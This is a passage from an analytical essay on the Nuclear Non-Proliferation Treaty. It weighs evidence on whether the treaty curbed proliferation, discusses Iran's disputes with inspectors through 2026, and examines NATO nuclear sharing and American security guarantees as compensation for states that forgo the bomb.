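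The absence of nuclear war since 1945 also supports Waltz's argument less than it seems to. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for eighty years. The record is enough to rule out a very high risk, but not to show whether the risk is tiny or one that nobody should accept.

On balance, Sagan and Nye have the stronger argument. Waltz may be right that most nuclear rivals would usually be cautious, but his conclusion holds only if nearly every new nuclear state keeps its weapons safe in every crisis. The risk that some would fail is enough to make it much worse for rivals to all arm than to all abstain, as the security argument requires.

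The reply also raises a problem for the five nuclear-weapon states, though. Many of Sagan's examples are American, and he chose them partly because the American military was rich, experienced and under civilian control. If its routines nearly failed in 1962, established nuclear powers face the danger as well as new ones. A defender who uses Sagan to explain why Argentina is safer without nuclear weapons also has to explain why the United States is safer with them.

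## Evidence on whether the treaty has limited the spread

The security argument holds only if the NPT has kept some states from building nuclear weapons. If a state's neighbours would have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty, their promises may have reassured it but did not make it safer, and it accepted a lower status in return for very little.

### Kennedy's forecast

Defenders often begin with a prediction by President John F. Kennedy. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He added that the number could reach 25 in the 1970s, but today there are nine nuclear powers.

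Comparing Kennedy's forecast with the actual number of nuclear-armed states makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger. In a speech the same year as his forecast, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he argued that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of the weapons. His forecast was also proving too high before the NPT could have had much effect. When the treaty took effect in March 1970, there were six nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, rather than the ten he had feared.

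Four more states have built nuclear weapons since the treaty: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The pace fell from about one new nuclear-armed state every four years before the treaty to about one every fourteen years after it. Defenders would expect this slowdown, but it could also have happened because the states that most wanted nuclear weapons built them first.

Defenders can also cite *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the treaty when they built theirs. North Korea comes closest to an exception, since it separated plutonium while a member, but it tested a bomb only after announcing its withdrawal.

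### Programmes that governments gave up

Many governments have started work on nuclear weapons and then stopped. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, examine why. Any count of such cases depends on what qualifies as a programme, because some governments paid for a few studies and others built secret factories. Here are eight well-known cases:

| State | Joined the NPT | Ended its weapons work |
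| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1969 | 1991, after losing the Gulf War |
| Sweden | 1970 | Late 1960s |
| Taiwan | 1970 | Late 1970s and again in 1988, under American pressure |
| South Korea | 1975 | Late 1970s, under American pressure |
| Libya | 1975 | 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain |
| South Africa | 1991 | Around 1990 |
| Argentina | 1995 | Around 1990 (whether it ever wanted a bomb is disputed) |
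| Brazil | 1998 | Around 1990 |

None of the eight governments ended its nuclear weapons programme simply because it had joined the treaty. Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had already given up theirs when they joined, so membership confirmed an earlier decision. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes for years as members. Taiwan and South Korea also continued theirs after ratifying, until the United States made them stop.

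The table, however, lists only abandoned programmes, so it leaves out the cases that would most support the treaty, those of governments that never started a programme because they were members. The treaty may also have had an effect before anyone signed it. Swedish politicians decided whether to build a bomb during the Geneva talks, when opponents could point to the prospect of a treaty.

Specialists disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers think it "played the pivotal role" in halting the spread, but Knox and Squassoni also list secret programmes in Iraq and Iran and unreported activities in South Korea and Egypt. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. The treaty lacked effective verification, and six states with active weapons programmes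 had stayed out.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

States that do not want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join a treaty against them, so a low rate of proliferation among members may only reflect who joined. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Suppose ninety of a hundred countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and join the treaty. The other ten want a bomb and stay out, and four of them build one. No member has the bomb and 40 per cent of non-members do, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

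The members of the real treaty are more varied. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes governments that never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, because allies pressed them or because they wanted nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of punishment then held them back. In some countries, new leaders regret that their predecessors joined but stay because leaving would reveal their plans. All of them appear in the data simply as members, and every government has a reason to say that it never wanted a bomb.

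A proper experiment would assign treaty membership at random, which nobody can do. The same CSIS article calls this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, meaning that the available data cannot separate the cause from other influences. Governments also hide their programmes, and so few states have acquired the bomb that dating one programme differently can change a study's result. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

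The treaty may be useful even if it only sorts states by their existing intentions. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's memberships across the non-proliferation regime reveal its intentions to other governments, which helps them decide whether to punish a violation. By the same reasoning, Argentina could learn something about what Brazil intends from Brazil's decision to join. But the signal is unreliable, since Iraq was one of the first states to join and later sought nuclear weapons.

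### Fuhrmann and Lupu's study

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation, so their data include Egypt both before it ratified the treaty, as in 1975, and after, as in 1985.

They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by that year, given its circumstances. They then paired observations with very similar estimates in which one country had joined and the other had not. For example, two middle-sized countries in 1975 might each have a hostile neighbour, a reactor and an estimated 60 per cent chance of having ratified. If only one had joined, comparing them is fairer than comparing Switzerland with Pakistan. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched observations to see whether members were less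 likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

They found that members were less likely to do either. The estimated chance that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent for a member.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If one of the two countries in the example stays out of the treaty because its prime minister privately wants a bomb, the model still treats the pair as alike. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not account for every relevant difference. They also tested how large the effect of hidden differences would have to be to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. The CSIS article calls theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but warns that the relationship may still not be causal.

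Secret programmes are another reason for caution. Members have to hide weapons work from inspectors as well as spies, while Pakistan, as a non-member, only had to hide it from spies. If more programmes remain undiscovered among members than among non-members, the study overstates the treaty's effect. But the treaty's export rules also slowed countries outside it, such as India, which would narrow the gap between the two groups and could lead the study to understate the effect.

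The study is good evidence that the NPT had some effect, but much weaker evidence that the effect was sixfold. It also can't show whether members held back because of the treaty itself or because the United States was prepared to punish them.

### American sanctions

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College (not the Miller of *Nuclear Collisions*), argues that sanctions are more effective than they appear. A government that fears them will probably never start a nuclear programme, so Washington never has to impose them. The governments that do start are mostly the ones that have decided they can withstand them. Sanctions have a poor reputation because governments such as Pakistan's endured them and carried on, but Miller argues that judging sanctions by these cases overlooks the governments they deterred.

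Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the United States began to use them regularly. He finds that since then sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, reviewers largely accepted this, and one of them, Julia Macdonald, called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

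Miller has also applied the argument to civilian reactors, which many people regard as a first step towards a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions.

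This supports the case for the wider regime. The United States can punish a violation only if someone detects it, and safeguards help detect violations. The treaty also gives other governments a common standard, which makes it easier for them to join in sanctions without seeming merely to side with the United States. The promise of civilian technology, which critics of the treaty sometimes see as a dangerous giveaway, also creates trade that suppliers can threaten to cut off.

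But the same findings weaken the claim that the treaty alone limited the spread. American law can penalise countries outside the NPT as well as members, so some of the deterrence might have existed without a treaty. The effects of the treaty and of American sanctions are difficult to separate because the treaty's largest wave of new members came in the 1970s, when the sanctions became credible. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate of the treaty's effect may therefore include some of the effect of American pressure.

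Members' reasons for restraint matter to the apartheid charge. If they forgo nuclear weapons because they trust one another's promises, the treaty is a fairly cooperative arrangement. If many do so because they fear the United States, one of the five states exempt from the ban is enforcing it on the non-exempt members. Coe and Vaynman's model allows that a state can be safer under such an arrangement, but the state can still resent it.

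Sanctions also need a believable offer to lift them, because a government that expects them to continue whatever it does has little reason to comply. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief once a state agrees to a bargain, including clearer legal rules about what business companies may then do with that state.

### Leaders who did not want a bomb

Some scholars think domestic politics is the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compares how leaders in East Asia and the Middle East stay in power. A government that depends on exports and foreign investment has reason to avoid a weapons programme that would alarm its customers and lenders. One that relies on protected industries and hostility to foreigners has less to lose. This helps explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ended up without the bomb while North Korea built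 one. Egypt also fits reasonably well, since Sadat ratified the NPT while opening the economy to foreign business.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that very few leaders want nuclear weapons enough to take the drastic step of building them. Those who do tend to combine intense fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation's ability to stand up to it. Hymans maintains that Argentina's leaders never decided to build a bomb, even under military rule. If he is right, Brazil had largely imagined the danger that Argentina's later promises removed.

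Australia shows why statistical studies have trouble isolating the treaty's effect. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb and did not ratify the treaty. Gough Whitlam's government, which had no such ambition, ratified it in January 1973, within weeks of taking office. In a data set, Australia would count as a country that joined and did not build a bomb, but the change of leader may explain both.

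Domestic politics and the treaty can also work together. An outward-looking government may value membership because suppliers insist on it. Once the state has joined, a later government that wants a bomb must deceive inspectors or withdraw publicly. CSIS lists domestic politics as one of the two main reasons optimists give for the treaty's effect. The other is that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing, and reducing that uncertainty was central to the theory of mutual restraint.

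The treaty probably reduced proliferation, and it probably mattered most for governments that were undecided or might have changed their minds. The security argument holds even if the effect was smaller than Fuhrmann and Lupu found. If India's bomb led to Pakistan's, preventing even one new nuclear state may prevent others.

### Iran's disputes with the inspectors

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began in 2002, when an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2005 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Such reversals make later offers of relief hard to believe. Iran afterwards began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need.

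On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the twelve-day campaign. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

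The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) puts the stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms (972 pounds). Attacks hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

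Iran still accepts that the treaty binds it, but its foreign ministry said in November 2026 that nobody could expect normal cooperation with inspectors while its facilities remained open to attack, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*. Inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to access.

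Article III contains no exception for a country under attack, so the four Western governments have the better legal case. But Iran has a serious practical worry, because an accurate report on where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. Two governments that receive the IAEA's reports, or have close access to them, have already bombed it.

### Whether membership protects a state

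Many Iranians conclude that membership gave them nothing. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, links the calls to reconsider membership to a loss of confidence in safeguards after the attacks. ABC Color reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi complained at a conference in Doha in December that the whole world had watched while Iranian facilities were bombed. He has also said that the religious decree against nuclear weapons "belonged to the late supreme leader", Ali Khamenei, who died in the first strikes of the 2026 war. According to The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026), he said that whether to change nuclear policy was now "a legitimate question".

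Outlook India reports that Ahmad Bakhshayesh, a member of Iran's parliament, has suggested that if Iran changes its policy, it should build a bomb first and withdraw from the NPT afterwards. That would violate the treaty, but it would avoid giving Iran's enemies the three months' warning that comes with notice of withdrawal.

Defenders reply that the NPT never promised to protect its members from attack and obliges no one to defend them. They add that Iran behaved differently from members that kept their promises. Brazil and Japan also enrich uranium, but they have not been bombed for it because other governments mostly believe that their programmes are peaceful. On this view, Iran was attacked because it enriched uranium close to weapons grade while obstructing the inspectors who could have vouched for its programme.

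This reply is strong on Iran's conduct but weaker on the treaty's fairness, because Israel has nuclear weapons, admits no inspectors to its weapons programme and took part in bombing Iran, a treaty member with no known nuclear weapon. An Iranian official can accept every finding against his government and still ask why the state inside the treaty received the heavier penalty.

Iran is also ambiguous evidence on whether the treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Defenders can point out that it has spent more than two decades under suspicion without testing a weapon, but sanctions, sabotage, the 2015 agreement, Khamenei's decree and finally bombing could each account for some of that delay. The treaty helped to expose the programme and gave other governments a reason to act, though no one can say how far Iran would have gone without it.

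The war has made restraint less attractive to Iran in both ways the earlier worked example allowed for. Iran has more to fear from nuclear-armed states, and inspectors are less likely to catch it if it cheats. Its neighbours also lose some of the reassurance the NPT was supposed to give them. Saudi Arabia, for example, now has to guess what happened to 440 kilograms of enriched uranium.

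## Nuclear protection for allies that give up the bomb

A neighbour's promise not to build the bomb does not protect a state from countries that already have it. Japan is within range of Chinese, Russian and North Korean nuclear missiles and has none of its own, but the United States has promised to defend it. Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to use its nuclear weapons in defence of an ally. People often call this protection a nuclear umbrella and the non-nuclear-weapon states under it umbrella states. Defenders of the NPT argue that the protection compensates these states for the weapons they gave up. It is a closer substitute for those weapons than reactors or fuel, because it also deters attack.

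The worked example of two rivals shows roughly how much a nuclear umbrella might help. In that example, a state that lost 1.5 through its exposure to existing nuclear powers (*h*) needed inspectors with a better than 83 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the state believes its ally will protect it, and that protection removes four-fifths of the loss, *h* falls to 0.3 and the necessary chance of detection falls to (1 + 0.3)/3, or about 43 per cent.

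### What makes the promise believable

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Europeans had to ask whether an American president would risk an attack on Chicago to defend Hamburg. The alliance treaties leave room for doubt, and no court can order a president to launch a missile. NATO's Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it lets each member take whatever action "it deems necessary".

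Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, describes the difficulty a protector faces in committing to defend an ally. If the commitment looks weak, the ally may fear abandonment and want its own bomb, but an ally that sees the commitment as unconditional may take risks that drag its protector into a war.

A public treaty helps because a government that breaks one loses the trust of its other allies. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser tested this in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, using data on nuclear weapons that states stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. They found that formal alliances with nuclear-armed states deter attacks. In a summary for LSE (2014), they wrote that public commitments worked better than stationed weapons, and called the case for keeping American bombs in Europe "particularly weak". I expect some of that difference comes from where the weapons were stationed, but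 the finding still weakens the view that bombs on an ally's soil are what make the promise credible.

Lanoszka thinks allies care most about their protector's conventional troops. These troops can fight, and an attack that kills them makes it hard for the protector to stay out of the war. They also take part in joint planning, which gives the protector some control over what its ally does. He expects allies to become interested in the bomb when they see a large troop withdrawal coming.

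Fuhrmann and Sechser studied attackers and Lanoszka studied allies, so both could be right. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took a 95 per cent chance.

### How NATO's sharing fitted the treaty

The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954, and in 1957 NATO agreed to keep a stock of warheads there. The United States holds the warheads in peacetime. In a war, the president could release them for use by the host country's aircraft, whose crews train for the task. Hood lists five current hosts: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, the American ambassador in Bonn in the 1960s, George McGhee, called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because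 of the weapons there.

The United States had considered going much further. In December 1960 it proposed a multilateral force, which would have given NATO five submarines armed with nuclear missiles, with coded locks so that only the US president could decide to fire them. Selezneva (2025) reports in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that West Germany was the only strong supporter among the allies. Its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, regarded nuclear weapons as the decisive test of sovereignty. The Soviet Union opposed any German access to nuclear missiles, and the dispute held up the NPT talks for almost three years.

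American and Soviet negotiators settled most of the treaty's terms on nuclear sharing in a week at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York in September 1966. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how the Americans gave up the multilateral force. In exchange, the Soviets dropped wording that would have banned allies' "participation in" nuclear arrangements, their "access" to weapons, their training, and the placing of weapons on their territory. The remaining text banned transferring warheads or control over them. It did not cover aircraft, so a West German squadron could own the bomber and practise with it.

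That December NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany had a permanent seat. West German Chancellor Ludwig Erhard had told President Johnson that nobody still expected shared nuclear hardware, as long as Germans knew what say they would have in strategy.

On 28 April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviets their written interpretation of the draft treaty. Under this interpretation, stationing nuclear weapons on allied soil transferred neither the weapons nor control over them until a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". The Soviets received the document without comment.

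Specialists still argue about that silence. Alberque, who worked at NATO when he wrote, concludes that the two governments deliberately drafted the treaty to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. Degtyarev and Semenov (2025), in *Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, find only a tacit understanding that challenging the American reading in public would endanger the deal. Hood quotes a 1968 letter in which Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, wrote that the Soviets "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". The letter makes it hard to claim that Moscow agreed with the American reading, but Moscow plainly knew what the Americans meant to do and signed anyway.

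The Soviet Union also had its own weapons in eastern Europe. Selezneva writes that Moscow never gave its allies access to them. But Pacific Forum (2025) cites research by Jaroslaw Palka on the Vistula Programme, a plan to supply the Polish army with nuclear weapons in wartime.

Most other governments had less information. Hood finds no sign that the full Geneva committee ever discussed the American interpretation. The United States published it on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it. Members could see the treaty's main inequality in its text, but some did not know how much room the drafters had left for allies.

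The wartime clause is the weakest part of the American position. IEER (2000) published the objection that once a loaded aircraft is on the runway, the pilot from the non-nuclear-weapon state controls the bomb. Hood adds that nothing in the NPT suspends the treaty during a war. Members' right to withdraw suggests that danger alone does not end their duties. In 1985 the members agreed that preventing proliferation "under any circumstances" depended on strict observance of Articles I and II. Hood finds the text too ambiguous to settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful. That seems right to me, so defenders can call peacetime sharing permissible but should not call its legality settled.

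In 2014, Russia began accusing NATO of violating the treaty. In 2023 it stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and President Putin said he was doing what the Americans had done for decades.

### Whether protected states want the bomb less

States seek nuclear guarantees because they are in danger, and danger is also why they think about the bomb. Simply comparing protected states with unprotected ones, such as South Korea with Costa Rica, would therefore reveal little about whether guarantees work. This limits what can be concluded from figures that seem to count against them. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. Five of NATO's fourteen allies did so by the 1970s, against one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance.

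Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make states significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

A security commitment can calm a state's fear of abandonment but also raise its fear of being dragged into someone else's war. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) argues that a threatened state may therefore refuse some kinds of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. If so, more American hardware won't always better compensate an ally for giving up the bomb.

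Neil Narang compared alliances by how precise their terms are and how developed their institutions. Non-nuclear states in the more precise and institutionalised alliances were less likely to pursue a bomb, and they also spent less on defence. I find the second result more telling. A government that gave up the bomb only because its ally threatened it would have no reason to cut its army as well, whereas one that felt safer might. (It might also cut its army because it expected the ally to pay, but then it must have trusted the ally to turn up.)

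These are still correlations, and they share a problem with the studies of treaty membership. Governments may give firm guarantees to allies they already trust not to build a bomb.

### West Germany

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a security guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally non-nuclear, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. An insecure state can never be sure that a promise will last, so it wants a bomb as insurance even while it is protected. The protector responds by threatening to leave if the ally arms and promising to stay if the ally stops. Gerzhoy expects this to work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces.

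The worked example can include both halves. Suppose a state caught cheating also loses its protector, which lowers its payoff by *a*. Cheating is then worth 4 − (3 + *a*)*p* on average and keeping the promise is worth 3 − *h*, so keeping the promise is worth more only if *p* exceeds (1 + *h*)/(3 + *a*).

| Situation of an exposed state | *h* | *a* | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
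| No protector | 1.5 | 0 | over 83% |
| Protector that would stay whatever happened | 0.3 | 0 | over 43% |
| Protector that would leave a cheat | 0.3 | 1 | over 33% |

In this example the assurance has a much larger effect than the threat, but that depends on the numbers. With a weaker guarantee or a more dependent ally, the threat would matter more.

Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found Gerzhoy's account convincing. Washington had given Bonn hundreds of thousands of troops, a treaty and physical access to nuclear weapons, perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, yet Bonn was still interested in a bomb. This is hard to reconcile with Monteiro and Debs's argument in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that weak states seek the bomb when they lack an ironclad guarantee. Miller also noted that Bonn's interest revived when Johnson dropped the multilateral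 force. This complicates the idea of a simple threat, because some share in the hardware seems to have been part of what Bonn wanted in return.

Some dispute that West Germany wanted its own bomb. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* argues that researchers have exaggerated its ambitions by reporting only the evidence that fits and by treating joint projects with allies as steps towards a national weapon. It says they also combine what German leaders may have wanted in the 1950s with a nuclear industry that the country acquired a decade later. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* describes opposition within the country, including mass protests in the late 1950s and a 1957 manifesto in which leading physicists rejected nuclear weapons for Germany.

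Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the NPT, and conservatives feared it would leave West Germany "defenseless" against Moscow. Willy Brandt's government signed it in November 1969, soon after taking office. According to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969), Secretary of State William Rogers marked the signing by reaffirming American guarantees to NATO and West Germany. He also said that the UN Charter gave nobody the right to intervene there unilaterally by force, a right Moscow had claimed under the Charter's old clauses on enemy states. It looks very much like the United States gave these assurances in return for the signature.

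I think American pressure was only part of the reason West Germany signed the treaty, because Kiesinger's government faced the same pressure and did not sign.

### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started work on a bomb. Between 1974 and 1976, Washington pushed him to stop, making clear that South Korea could lose the alliance, loans and reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant.

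Then Jimmy Carter promised to withdraw the remaining American ground troops from South Korea. According to Lanoszka, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador in 1977 that the United States might offer his country the same nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one and American nuclear weapons were on its soil. Carter eventually dropped his plan. South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s.

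Lanoszka uses this history against Gerzhoy. He asks how a threat of abandonment can stop a state from seeking the bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes the state want it. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better, and that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at an early stage. In principle, the threat can work if the ally believes it can keep its protector by stopping, since arming would then put that protection at risk, whereas an ally that expects to be abandoned anyway has nothing to lose. Gerzhoy's mechanism therefore needs an assurance of continued protection, which Carter had just made hard to believe in 1977.

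Taiwan fared worse, because it lost its formal guarantee while the United States still expected it to go without the bomb. The United States pressed Taiwan to shut down suspicious nuclear work in the late 1970s. In December 1978 it announced that it would recognise Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan, which lapsed at the start of 1980. It continued to sell Taiwan arms, and when Taiwan's scientists returned to weapons work in the 1980s, it stopped them again.

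### Whether payment under threat is still payment

A nuclear umbrella can be compensation even if it depends on the ally staying non-nuclear, just as wages are pay even though they stop when the worker stops working. The threats against South Korea and West Germany also fall well short of what treaty law counts as coercion.

I think the better test is whether the ally's restraint gained it anything it would not otherwise have had. South Korea's defence treaty dates from 1953, long before the NPT or Park's programme. When American officials put the treaty at risk in the 1970s, they were asking for a new concession in return for keeping an old promise. The protection was still worth having, but it was not a new benefit. West Germany does better on this test. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO the next year, and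 in the 1960s it gained its seat in the planning group.

If Seoul gave up the bomb under threat of losing the alliance, it presumably valued the alliance more, which is some evidence that the umbrella was valuable. That doesn't make the umbrella equal to what South Korea gave up, because a state can have both, as Britain and France do with their own weapons and NATO membership. An umbrella state has only the protection, which another government can withdraw. Taiwan's experience suggests that this risk makes the protection worth much less.

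So the nuclear umbrella counts as compensation for most of the states it covers. But it is partial and revocable, and the United States asked some of those states to give up the bomb in return for protection it had already promised them.

### States with no umbrella

The larger problem with this defence is that it covers few states. NATO has 29 members without nuclear weapons of their own. Japan, South Korea and Australia also have American nuclear protection, and Belarus has Russian protection. Russia's other treaty allies are harder to classify. That makes 33 protected states among about 185 non-nuclear members of the NPT, leaving roughly 150 that made the same promise but have no nuclear protector.

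India anticipated this, and its delegate in Geneva said that there "cannot be three categories of nations", meaning nuclear nations, their non-nuclear allies and everyone else. India also asked the major powers for a guarantee in 1967 but did not get one it considered reliable. Instead, the unprotected states received a Security Council resolution in June 1968, drafted by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It said that the Council would have to act at once if anyone attacked a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear weapons, but any permanent member, including one that had carried out the attack, could veto that action.

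Defenders can fairly reply that many of the listed states, such as Uruguay, lose little by having no nuclear protector, because nobody is threatening them with nuclear weapons. An umbrella also carries risks, since a country that hosts foreign nuclear weapons becomes a target and may be drawn into its protector's wars. More than a hundred states have instead joined nuclear-weapon-free zones, which cover Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia. Members agree to keep nuclear weapons out, and the treaties have protocols in which the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. In the worked example, joining a zone is another way to lower *h*.

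The five nuclear-weapon states have been slow to promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of nuclear-weapon-free zones. The United States has ratified the protocols containing this promise only for Latin America. By the middle of 2025, none of the five had signed the protocol for Southeast Asia, almost thirty years after the zone's treaty opened for signature. A promise not to attack also gives little protection if the state that made it decides to attack, as Ukraine found when Russia invaded.

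The reply fails for states that face a nuclear-armed opponent and have no protector, such as Ukraine and Iran. These states are few, but compensation would matter most to them. Need is only one of the reasons protectors choose allies. Ukraine has no nuclear umbrella, although it is in greater danger than neighboring Poland, which has one.

### Doubts about American guarantees

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, many states under the American nuclear umbrella have wondered how long their protection will last. *Germany's Nuclear Education*, by Volpe and Kühn, describes an earlier debate in Germany after Trump's election in 2016, in which a few members of the elite tested the taboo on a German bomb. This time, Friedrich Merz said before he became chancellor that Germany should talk to Britain and France about nuclear protection.

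In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss protecting European allies with French nuclear weapons. In July, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. In March 2026 Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and could temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to allied countries. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

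France and Britain have about 500 warheads between them, far fewer than the United States. Their threats may be easier to believe because they are closer to the danger. But Poles who doubt that the United States would risk one of its own cities to defend them could have the same doubt about France. Britain has acted as though Europe still needs the Americans. In June 2025 it said it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear sharing mission.

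South Koreans have gone further in considering a bomb of their own. The government has kept its promise under the NPT not to build one. It repeated that promise in the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning. Few exchanges of restraint for protection are as explicit, yet in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, 76 per cent still supported building a bomb, the highest share since the institute began asking in 2010. Support usually falls when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the alliance, so the figure overstates how many would accept those consequences.

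In September 2025 Saudi Arabia, an NPT member without nuclear protection, signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that the pact covered nuclear weapons and then denied it. The pact may still give Saudi Arabia some nuclear protection.

All these arrangements depend on some state keeping nuclear weapons. Hood argues that Article VI now rules out nuclear sharing, because the treaty's members have to keep moving towards disarmament and sharing should have ended long ago. China told the 2010 review conference that states should give up nuclear umbrellas as well. If the United States disarmed while Russia did not, Poland would lose the protection it gets in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. A defender of the treaty who justifies the American arsenal to Poland by pointing to this protection will find it harder to tell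 Nigeria, which has no umbrella, that the arsenal is only temporary.

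## The argument that the inequality is temporary

To countries without a nuclear protector, such as Nigeria, defenders usually justify the American arsenal by saying that the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their weapons only temporarily. In a 2007 article quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, the British international relations scholar William Walker asked how governments could claim that nuclear weapons prevented war in some hands and made it more likely in others. Part of the answer, he wrote, was that the recognised nuclear powers held them as "a temporary trust". Under this justification, non-proliferation was a "provisional norm" that disarmament would eventually replace.

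According to this argument, the NPT's two classes of states differ only in timing, because every state is supposed to end up without nuclear weapons and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states will get there later. The inequality is like that between a trustee and a beneficiary. Few people would call it unjust for an uncle to control an orphan's inheritance until she turns eighteen, but they would think differently if he still controlled it when she was fifty.

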